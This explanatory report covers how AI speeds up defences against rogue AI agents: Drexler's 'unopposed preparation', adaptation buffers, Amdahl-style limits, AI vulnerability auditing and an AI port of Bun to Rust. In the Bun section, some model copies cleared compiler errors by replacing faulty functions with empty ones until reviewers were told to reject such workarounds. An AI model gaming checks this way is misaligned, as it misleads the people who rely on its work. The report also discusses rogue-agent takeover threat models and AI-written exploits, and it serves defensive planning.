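# What AI can and cannot speed up in building defences against rogue AI agents

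## What a defensive buildout is and what sets its length

A defensive buildout is the work of finding weaknesses in software, infrastructure and public health, producing fixes or protective goods, and getting them into use before attackers can exploit the weaknesses. Attackers could include rogue agents, which are AI systems that pursue their own goals outside human control. A buildout might cover the software in a hospital, the controllers in a water plant, and stocks of masks and vaccines against an engineered disease.

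Defenders expect to do much of this work with AI, which already does parts of it far faster than people can. Other parts are still limited by how fast factories can produce, committees can decide and living cells can grow. Whether defenders finish in time depends on how long the whole buildout takes and on their head start, which is the time between when they gain a capability and when rogue agents or other attackers gain an equal one.

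### Drexler's case for unopposed preparation

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that highly capable AI would arrive as services, systems that each perform a bounded task such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. Writers on AI risk had long pictured superintelligence as a single agent that improves itself and then acts on the world. In Drexler's account, developers would automate AI research piece by piece and use the new tools to build more services, until the collection could do more or less anything better than the best humans, without anyone needing to build a unified, autonomous agent. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

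Drexler inferred that if AI services reach a superintelligent level before agents do, people can use those services to secure the world in the meantime. He called this "unopposed preparation" because no superintelligent opponent would yet exist to interfere. A world that had prepared well enough could later live alongside powerful agents with hostile goals, because its defences would deny them the physical means to take over.

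Much of Drexler's argument rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a "superpower". An agent has a superpower in hacking, for example, only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have that superpower at a time. Drexler infers that superintelligence alone does not give an agent a superpower. An agent that hacks brilliantly gains little if defenders have already checked their systems with equally good tools. Drexler cites seL4, an operating-system core with mathematically proven security guarantees, as a sign that very strong defences are possible.

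The preparation would begin with a design competition, run in simulations that deliberately favour the attacker. Some AI services would look for ways to attack, and others would look for ways to block those attacks. Defenders would then deploy the winning designs, with resources to spare. From then on, they would also monitor what untrustworthy actors could physically do and maintain security measures strong enough to stop them.

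Drexler gives no timetable for any of this and calls the section "only an abstract sketch". He sets aside questions of human perceptions, preferences and opportunities, and does not explain how the interests of powerful, cautious actors might align well enough for them to act. In a real programme, these matters often take the longest. AI services could run a design competition at the speed of computers, but fitting the winning design into every hospital and water plant would be slower.

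Drexler also doesn't show that the interval would last. His argument establishes that services can come before agents, but the gap could be only a few weeks. Once good services exist, someone could connect one that makes plans to one that carries them out, give them internet access, and have something close to an agent. Drexler replies that agents offer no compelling value beyond what services provide. That may be true for most companies, but it is a poor answer when someone hopes to seize power before anyone else has prepared.

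Richard Ngo took a middle position in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with Drexler. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the claim that services would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But Ngo expected strong pressure to take people out of the loop, since a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice only slows the company down. Ngo thought unified agents would eventually overtake collections of services, so the period in which services lead would be temporary.

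Later developments weakened the idea of separate services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reassessment written more than four years after the report, criticises it for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. A general model that searches code for flaws for a defender can, with different instructions, do the same for an attacker. Defenders can therefore no longer count on protective services arriving before dangerous agents, and much of their lead now comes from decisions about who gets access to models. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic gave its most cyber-capable model, Mythos, to a small group of organisations under a partnership named Project Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, describe this as a kind of quarantine that gives defenders time.

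### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this kind of interval an adaptation buffer. It is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier of AI and becoming widely available, when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer exists because training the best model in the world costs more each year, while matching any fixed level of performance costs less. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can therefore restrict a dangerous capability for a while, but a permanent ban would mean policing ever smaller computers. Toner prefers to use the delay to build defences, such as by helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and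 stockpiling protective equipment.

The buffer gets longer if developers delay the wide release of a new capability, or if researchers forecast the capability so that preparation can start sooner. Forecasting helps because some of the work in a buildout needs no advanced AI. For example, a health ministry that trusts a forecast can order masks today.

Toner limits the argument to misuse by people and explicitly excludes AI takeover, where she is much less confident that adaptation would work. For rogue agents, the adaptation buffer is a fair guide to the defenders' head start if the agent runs on an openly available model. But if the agent emerges from a frontier model inside the company that built it, it has the capability as soon as defenders do, or earlier if the company has not yet shared the model with anyone. The head start may then be much shorter than the buffer, and could be zero.

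In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also described the present as a "defender's window" before advanced offensive capabilities spread. Estimates of the window's length vary. Ee and Kraprayoon put the past lag of openly available models behind the frontier at about eight months.

A buffer helps only if defenders use the time to prepare. Ee and Kraprayoon illustrate this with China's experience of Covid-19. Lockdowns eliminated the virus inside the country, and for two years people there could travel freely. But China's vaccines were less potent than the mRNA vaccines used elsewhere, and too few of the vulnerable elderly took them. When the restrictions ended, a devastating wave of deaths followed. Software could likewise be unprepared when the time gained by restricting access to AI models runs out.

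### The steps of a buildout

How much of that work fits into a given period depends on the steps involved. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a repeating cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, implements it and measures the result. For a buildout, the implementation step needs to be divided further, because most of the delay occurs there.

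| Step | A flaw in hospital software | A vaccine against a new pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search the code for errors an attacker could use | Detect and identify the pathogen |
| Fix or design | Write a patch, a change that removes the flaw | Design a candidate vaccine |
| Check | Confirm that the flaw is real and that the patch breaks nothing else | Run trials in animals and people |
| Approve | Get an accountable person to allow the change | Get a licence from a regulator |
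| Make or buy | Replace devices too old to patch | Manufacture the doses |
| Install | Put the patch on every affected machine | Vaccinate people |
| Coordinate | Agree with the vendor and other users when to publish the flaw | Share samples, data and supplies between countries |

The order is approximate. Coordination runs alongside the other steps, and work that fails a check goes back to the designers. Many flaws can be fixed without new equipment, so those fixes skip the fifth step.

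AI helps most with the steps near the top of the table, which consist of reading, reasoning and writing. For the steps further down, Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why known remedies go unused: people do not share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack the money or skill to act, and countries fail to act together. Their example is smoking. Its harms were widely understood decades before measures reduced it, and better research into lung disease would not have shortened that delay much.

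### Amdahl's law and the floor

Simple arithmetic shows how much speeding up one step can help. Gene Amdahl applied it to computers with many processors working side by side in his 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. About 40% of the instructions in typical computing jobs were data-management housekeeping, which appeared to run only in sequence. A dedicated machine might cut that overhead by a factor of two, though probably not by three. Even then, the overhead would limit the computer to between five and seven times its sequential speed, however many processors were added. Amdahl concluded that effort spent speeding up the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

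The same reasoning applies to any programme whose steps follow one another. Let T be the programme's length without AI, p the share of that time that AI can speed up, and s the speed-up factor, meaning how many times faster that share runs with AI. The new length T′ is

T′ = T × [(1 − p) + p/s]

The first term in the brackets is the part AI does not speed up, and the second is the part it does. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the length approaches T × (1 − p). This floor is the time the programme would still take if every step AI can speed up took no time. AI can therefore speed up the whole programme by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p). UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a university teaching page, gives the limit in this form.

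If AI can speed up 16 months of work in a 24-month programme, then p, the share it can speed up, is two-thirds. AI does not shorten the other eight months.

| Speed-up factor s | Accelerated part (months) | Whole programme (months) | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 16 | 24 | 1× |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 1.5× |
| 10 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 2.5× |
| 100 | 0.16 | 8.16 | 2.9× |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8 | 3× |

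The first tenfold improvement saves 14.4 months, but the next, from 10 to 100, saves less than a month and a half. At that stage a manager would do far better to shorten the eight months of work that AI doesn't speed up. With s at 10, halving those eight months brings the total down to 5.6 months, which no improvement in the AI could achieve.

If defenders have a 12-month head start, a speed-up factor of 10 lets them finish the programme with more than two months to spare, when they would otherwise finish too late. If the head start is six months, no speed-up factor would let them finish in time, so they must either shorten the slow part or start the programme before the head start begins.

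The floor also means that AI could favour attackers even if it sped up the same kinds of work equally on both sides. Suppose an attacker needs 30 months to prepare and the defenders need 24, so the defenders finish six months earlier. AI then makes all of the attacker's work ten times faster, but only 16 months of the defenders' work, because the other 8 months can't be shortened. The attacker is now ready after 3 months and the defenders after 9.6. The example assumes that the attacker has no slow steps of its own, which is too pessimistic for an attack that needs a laboratory or a factory but more realistic for one carried out entirely through software.

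### The critical path

Amdahl's law treats a programme as a single sequence of steps, but real programmes run several sequences at once. Project managers call the longest chain of steps that must follow one another the critical path. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the audit office of the US Congress, explains that this path determines the earliest date a programme can finish. A step off the critical path has float, which is the amount of time it can slip before it delays the finish.

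A water utility might have to patch its software and replace some old controllers. Finding the flaws, writing the patches and testing them takes eight months. Getting a budget for the controllers takes three months, and the manufacturer needs nine more to build and deliver them. Once both the patches and the controllers are ready, technicians install everything in a single four-month round. The utility finishes after 16 months, of which 12 go to getting the controllers and four to installation. The software work could take four months longer without delaying the finish.

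AI that speeds up the software work tenfold cuts it from eight months to less than one. The utility still finishes after 16 months, because the patches have to wait for the controllers. Someone who added up all the work (24 months) and put it into Amdahl's formula would calculate that AI saves 7.2 months, even though the finishing date would not change. In the formula, p has to be the share of the critical path that AI speeds up.

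Shortening the critical path can make another path critical. Suppose the manufacturer delivers the controllers in four months instead of nine. They are now ready after seven months, but without AI the software still takes eight, so the utility finishes after 12 months and gains only four months from a five-month improvement. The software work is now the critical path. Using AI on it would shorten the project, but only by one month, because after that the controllers would again determine the finish date. GAO's *Best Practice 6* advises managers to watch near-critical paths because they are likely to overtake the existing critical path.

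### Backlogs

Both calculations so far assume a fixed amount of work, but speeding up one step can send more work to the next. If AI searches code ten times faster, its users are more likely to search ten times as much code than to finish the same search in a tenth of the time. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that roughly this happened in 2026, when frontier models found flaws faster and in greater numbers but repairs did not increase to match.

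Suppose researchers report 500 flaws a month to a team that can fix 100. The backlog of unfixed flaws grows by 400 a month and reaches 2,400 after six months. The team can never catch up while reports keep arriving at that rate. If the reports stop completely after six months, the team needs another 24 months to clear the backlog, which brings the total repair time to two and a half years.

More generally, if flaws arrive at a rate a and the team fixes them at a lower rate f, a search of t months leaves a backlog of (a − f) × t, which takes (a − f) × t/f months to clear. A team that doubles its output to 200 fixes a month has 1,800 flaws left after the same six months and clears them in nine months, compared with 24 for the original team. If the rate of discovery doubles instead, the original team is left with 54 months of work.

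Finding flaws is still worthwhile, since they were already in the software and an attacker might have found them first. The team can also fix the serious ones first. If one in ten of the 500 monthly reports is serious, the team can fix all 50 promptly, provided somebody can pick them out. This is part of triage, in which people check whether a reported flaw is real, how bad it is and who must fix it. But triage capacity is limited too, and 500 reports a month may exceed it. Faster repair can likewise just shift the backlog to the people who test patches and the administrators who install them. Ee and Kraprayoon compare the danger to that faced by hospitals in the pandemic, which struggled because patients arrived faster than staff could admit them, even though the disease was treatable.

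### Three reasons a step is slow

The slow part of a programme is harder to speed up in some cases than in others. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks what a task needs besides intelligence. An air force, for example, needs planes as well as pilots, and more pilots are of little use when the planes have run out. Amodei lists several things that could hold back even an extremely capable AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints that come from people, and the laws of physics. For a buildout, the most useful way to sort the causes of delay is by what would remove them.

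Some steps depend on physical or biological processes that take time. Cells need time to grow, a trial that follows patients for six months can't finish sooner, and a ship needs weeks to cross an ocean. Amodei notes that animal experiments can take months and human experiments often take years, and that many have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. Defenders can start such steps early or run several at once. They can sometimes replace a step, for instance by using a laboratory test instead of an animal experiment, but developing and validating the replacement also takes time.

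Limited human attention slows other steps. A maintainer with 300 unread reports, or a hospital technician who looks after a thousand devices, works through them one at a time. More money, better sorting, or handing part of the judgement to AI can help, but handing over judgement requires trusting the AI. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that a regulated hospital or utility needs its own capacity to supervise a new tool before it can rely on it, and that this capacity takes time to build.

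Other delays come from rules that people could change, such as purchasing procedures, fixed waiting periods and legal requirements for certain kinds of trial. A government could in principle remove one of these rules in a day, but many of them control a risk that would return without them. Organisations test updates before installing them, for example, because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

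A single step often involves all three. In a vaccine trial, the immune response takes time to develop, the file waits for months because reviewers are short of time, and a rule requires repeating a study already done abroad. The mixture determines how much the minimum time can be reduced. Suppose the eight slow months in the earlier 24-month programme consist of three months of physical time, two of waiting for overworked staff and three required only by procedure. If AI speeds up the other 16 months of work by a factor of 10, the programme takes 9.6 months. If a government also hired enough staff and suspended the procedures, it would take 4.6. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, which would reduce the minimum further, but a defender with a head start of a few months has to plan around the current limits.

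## Finding flaws in existing code

Until recently, software security could improve only as fast as people found new flaws, as Anthropic noted in *Project Glasswing* (2026). AI has since largely removed that limit.

### How an AI audit works

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to look for flaws. They put a program and its source code into a sealed environment with no internet connection. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Many copies of the model then work at once, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy gets a different file, which makes it less likely that hundreds of them will find the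 same flaw.

Each agent gets a short prompt that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, and runs the program to check.

Mythos Preview found one flaw this way in FFmpeg, which nearly every major service that handles video uses to decode it. A common video format can split each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535, but FFmpeg also uses 65,535 to mean that a block belongs to no slice yet. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so their slice numbers never reach 65,535. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one gets the number 65,535. The decoder then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice, writes outside its own memory and crashes.

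The vulnerability had been in FFmpeg since 2010. Researchers had tested the program heavily by fuzzing, or feeding it millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Random files are very unlikely to include a frame with exactly the right number of slices, but an agent that reads the code can work out that it should build one.

When a test succeeds, the agent writes a report with the test and the steps to reproduce the problem. Another copy of the model then checks whether the flaw is real and important enough to pass on. Reports from Anthropic's commercial scanner also include the flaw's estimated severity, its likely impact, and instructions for a patch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*.

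### Why the search speeds up so well

The agents don't have to wait for one another, so nearly all of this work can run in parallel, and an auditor can shorten the search by renting more computers. If each run takes three hours, a thousand runs would keep one machine busy for 125 days, but a thousand machines could finish them in three hours. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and by morning they had a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack.

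The agents can also check much of their own work. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a program uses memory it shouldn't, so nobody has to judge whether the model's reasoning was sound. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 reports of memory errors found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla's engineers tried older models such as GPT-4, which only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be practical. The engineers later built a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, on top of their fuzzing system. The harness let the model write and run tests, so it could discard suspected bugs that it couldn't reproduce.

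A convincing but false report takes almost no effort to generate and can take a maintainer hours to refute. A report with a working exploit is much easier to handle. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that an engineer can verify such a report right away (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

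### What AI found in 2026

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Including flaws found by other means, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Other members of Project Glasswing had similar results. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Together, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity.

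Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and by May had 23,019 candidate flaws, which are distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities produced by the model, counted before anyone has checked them (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November the total was 37,966, but Anthropic's public record listed only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

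*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities published worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Another count, cited in KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's published vulnerabilities, or about 0.5%, so most of the increase came from other people's searches.

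The public catalogue is a rough guide to how many flaws people find, because one entry can cover many bugs. Mozilla, for example, published 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under three entries. The catalogue also leaves out undisclosed flaws.

It is unclear how long discovery will continue at this rate. Mozilla says it has not found all the bugs in Firefox. In November, researchers found a major flaw in the programming language Java, weeks after critical flaws in another language, PHP, set off a worldwide scramble. But Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, said the same month that he saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

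### How much credit the model deserves

The tenfold increases are not speed-up factors, because the work itself changed. Between Firefox 148 and Firefox 150, Mozilla was improving its harness as well as changing models. The security company Palo Alto Networks gave a comparison closer to a speed-up factor. It said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (simulated attacks on its own products) in under three weeks. That would be a factor of at least 17, though it rests on the company's own estimate.

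In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI examined public figures for 21 notable organisations in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that their high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. That is about 2.4 and 3.6 times the baseline, well short of tenfold, although publication lags behind discovery and the figures were likely to rise.

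Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less certain. Spending had risen sharply at the same time, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in usage credits for its models, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large codebase, so AISLE's result is only partial evidence that these models could have found the flaws themselves.

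curl, a widely used program for transferring data, offered a harder test. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview was available. The model reported five vulnerabilities. According to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability, which the maintainers rated low severity. curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. A codebase that other scanners have already searched has fewer flaws left to find, however, so the result says little about software that nobody has audited this way.

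The security expert Bruce Schneier was more sceptical, and in April he called the launch a "PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. In June he wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found something "fishy" in Anthropic's data, because the company reported many dangerous flaws but withheld the details, and almost none of the flaws had been patched.

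Anthropic withheld details of unpatched flaws to avoid helping attackers, but this made its claims hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's review supports part of Schneier's criticism, because earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It also found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time.

If Schneier is right, more defenders can start looking for flaws with public models, without waiting for access to a restricted one. But attackers can use the same public models, so restricting Mythos would give defenders a shorter head start than Anthropic's account suggests.

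### How accurate the findings are

A reproducible crash proves that the code has a fault, but not that an attacker could trigger the fault in normal use or would gain anything by doing so. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the bug is a vulnerability and how serious it is.

The largest review covered 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, tried to reproduce each one and reassessed its severity. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, so nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported closer agreement, with reviewers giving exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The later review is probably the better guide because it was much larger.

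A real finding may still be of little use to a maintainer. Anthropic's rate counts duplicates and problems that maintainers decide not to fix as real. In October 2026, professional testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects. Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

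Maintainers tend to rate flaws in their software as less serious than Claude does. In September 2026, Garrity of VulnCheck compared the ratings for findings that both had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity suspects that Claude applied a generic standard instead of expert instructions for judging severity. Maintainers also know how people use their software and which parts an outsider can reach. Only a small share of the findings had both ratings, so the gap could change as more maintainers respond.

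Garrity also questioned whether so many of the findings were real, because Anthropic's record contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This objection is weaker. Anthropic may withdraw an entry because someone has edited its details, and it marks an entry as a duplicate when two of its own findings are the same bug. The number of fixes depends mainly on how quickly people repair the software, and a real flaw can go unfixed for a long time.

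A much more detailed test came from curl in November 2026. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scanner sent the project 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 reports were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

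About 91% of the reports therefore identified a real problem, close to the rate in Anthropic's large review, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, so the maintainers had to assess nine reports for each one they confirmed. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of the scanner's reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but thought the scanner labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He was reconsidering whether curl should stay in the programme if later findings were as trivial.

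Of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited. It took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, but exploitation would also be rare if defenders had found the flaws first and patched them in time.

### What limits auditing

Searching costs money even when it finds nothing. Carlini and colleagues ran their system about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

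Auditing 1,000 projects at $20,000 each would cost $20 million, which a large AI company or a government could easily afford. Thorough coverage costs more. In a codebase of 50,000 files, one $20 run on each file would cost $1 million, and ten runs per file would cost $10 million. Ranking the files first saves much of this money, but defenders could miss a flaw in a file that looked harmless. A run that finds nothing doesn't prove a file is safe, and defenders have to search again when programmers change the code or a better model appears. Mozilla plans to scan each change as programmers submit it, which should mean searching much less code each time.

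Some programs are also hard to audit because the auditor has no source code. Companies often keep it secret and distribute only the compiled version, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Compiling usually removes the names and comments that help explain what the code is for. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could still reverse-engineer closed-source software. The security company Tenable included this ability in more than 500 hours of tests. Its *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* concludes that frontier AI is valuable in a security programme but needs a suitable harness and expert oversight.

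A company that still has its source code can scan it directly, but a utility with a 25-year-old controller may be unable to, because the manufacturer may have closed and the source code may be lost. Even if an AI finds a flaw in the compiled program, the utility may have no practical way to fix it.

Another difficulty with design flaws is that the rule they break may not appear anywhere in the code. Suppose a hospital's website lets any staff member open any patient's record by changing a number in the web address. Nothing crashes, and the program runs exactly as written. To recognise the flaw, an auditor needs to know who is allowed to see which records.

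AI can find some flaws of this kind. Mythos Preview discovered that an attacker could forge security certificates accepted by wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and so impersonate a bank's website. It was clear that nobody should be able to forge a certificate, and the model could prove the flaw by building a working exploit. In Firefox, Mozilla's system found that a part of the browser already under an attacker's control could send any wallpaper image to a more privileged part for decoding. This would be dangerous only if the image decoder had a flaw of its own, so triggering a crash could not show whether it mattered. Someone had to decide how far the privileged part should trust the image.

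Changes to a program's design can also make whole groups of flaws harder to exploit. Security researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox, which confines code from websites, by tampering with objects that the browser's privileged code relied on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. Its engineers later found many attempts to escape in the same way in the logs of their AI audits, and the change had blocked all of them.

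## Rewriting software and proving it correct

Fixing flaws one at a time doesn't stop programmers from making the same kinds of mistake again. They can remove whole classes of flaw at once by rewriting a program in a language that rules out certain errors, or by proving mathematically that the program does what it should. Both methods used to cost too much for nearly all software, but AI has made them much cheaper.

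### What a memory-safe language prevents

Programs in C and C++ can accidentally read or write parts of memory they shouldn't. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks a password. It sets aside eight bytes for the user's input and keeps a flag nearby that records whether the password was right. C doesn't check that the input fits, so a long input can run past the eight bytes and overwrite the flag, and the program then lets in someone who doesn't know the password.

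A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents this. Rust keeps track of each array's length and stops a program that tries to write past the end. Its compiler also tracks how long each piece of memory stays in use, and rejects programs that might use memory after giving it up, when that memory could already hold an attacker's data.

Wallach estimates that roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows come from memory errors in C or C++. The 2010 flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg is this kind of error. If the decoder had been written in safe Rust, a malicious video could still have crashed it, but it would have stopped before writing outside its own memory.

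Rust doesn't prevent logic errors. A hospital website that shows any patient's record to any member of staff would still do so if it were rewritten in Rust, and an encryption library that accepts forged certificates would still accept them. Rust programs can also crash when a value is missing, which led to an outage at Cloudflare in November 2025. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) counts 44 security advisories, none of them about memory errors, for the Rust tools that Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has adopted for basic commands such as copying files.

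Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code "unsafe" so that it can do things the compiler can't check, such as calling a library written in C. A mistake in one of these blocks can cause the same memory errors as in C.

### How AI ported Bun

Bun, a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. They constantly tested it with fuzzing and AddressSanitizer, but memory errors kept turning up.

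In May 2026, one engineer used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the process in detail. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the model's success.

Sumner first spent about three hours with the model working out how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, which the model wrote up as a guide. Rust also requires information about how long each piece of memory should last, which Zig code doesn't state, so copies of the model traced every data field through the program and proposed a lifetime for each.

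After a trial on three files, the copies translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the translator's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. At its fastest, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the program worked yet.

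Next, the code had to compile. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 copies of the model worked through in parallel. Some copies made errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The copies then ran Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked on the new version without changes. In the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner accepted the new code into the project once every test passed on all six supported platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

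Tests only cover behaviour that somebody thought to test. Sumner therefore had the model keep the Rust version as close as possible to the Zig original, so that people could compare the two side by side and spot other differences more easily. Sumner read a lot of the code this way and checked that the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies.

A close translation also keeps the old program's ways of handling memory, which often need unsafe blocks. In July, these blocks still held about 4% of Bun's Rust code, or roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Most were a single line that used a pointer from C++ or called a C library. Sumner expects the number to fall as the team rewrites the code in a more natural Rust style. It won't reach zero, because Bun depends on large C and C++ libraries that the port left unchanged, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser.

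### What happened after the port

The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, a check that something is true, but the kind of assertion the model chose in Rust is left out of the version that users receive. One of Bun's assertions also added a file to a list, so the released program stopped adding it, while the version that developers tested still worked.

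In another case, the model left a temporary value in the code, which lowered the limit on how many long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects reached the new limit and triggered an old bug, copied from the Zig code, that made the program attempt to write just past the end of a list. The Rust version crashed instead of corrupting memory.

Some memory errors survived the port. Three weeks later, a summary of changes to Bun, *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026), still listed fixes for code that used memory after freeing it. By July the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review and run 100 billion fuzz tests on the parts of Bun that read outside data. The fuzzing led to about 15 proposed fixes, which AI wrote and people reviewed.

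The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version. After building the same project 2,000 times in one test, the old version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one used 0.6.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from Rust. Sumner acknowledges that other Zig projects don't have Bun's bugs. Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner used to move fast and take on problems too early, with mediocre engineering results. A careful clean-up in Zig might have fixed many of the same bugs. But Rust's compiler will reject many such mistakes in future code, including code written in a hurry.

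Some users adopted the new version quickly. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, switched to it on 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. Prisma, which sells database software, moved its new hosting service to the Rust version after the old one kept trying to use dead database connections. But the maintainers of yt-dlp, a popular video downloader, began to phase out support for Bun, partly because AI had rewritten it, according to the news aggregator backlist.

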